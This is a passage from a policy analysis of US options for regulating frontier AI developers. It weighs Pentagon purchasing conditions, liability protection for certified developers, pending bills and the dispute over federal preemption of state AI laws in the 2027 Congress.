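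However, a statute clearly authorising a company-wide condition would not give the government more leverage, because a leading developer could still refuse the condition if it was expensive. And if Congress could agree to regulate all of a supplier's frontier models, it could probably use its power over interstate commerce to regulate every frontier developer directly, so the condition would lose most of its legal advantage.

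The remaining advantages of purchasing conditions are mostly political. Members of Congress who oppose a new regulator may still support high standards for what the government buys, and they can attach those standards to the annual defence authorisation act. A purchasing condition also raises fewer free speech problems than requiring developers to get a licence before publishing model weights.

Congress could offer developers legal protection, which is more valuable than contracts. Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Like a funding condition, this is voluntary, but it could attract developers that sell nothing to the government. However, some victims would lose the chance to claim compensation from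 the developer. Amodei rejects that trade, writing that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Prospects in the next Congress

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Conner describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier models. He wants Congress to let the President temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. The No Adversarial AI Act is closer to a funding condition, but it concerns a model's country of origin and would not require American developers to test anything.

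Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. President Trump can veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour light regulation.

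State law may be the hardest issue to settle. The administration wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules, while Amodei wants one that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept only a very narrow override on frontier safety. A compromise might override state laws only on the subjects the federal law covers, but that would be bad for safety if the federal duties were weaker than California's.

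A purchasing condition could avoid this dispute because it need not affect state law. The defence act would also be hard to veto. President Trump vetoed that year's act in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. A requirement to test the models that the Pentagon buys is therefore more likely to pass the next Congress than a general power to block training.
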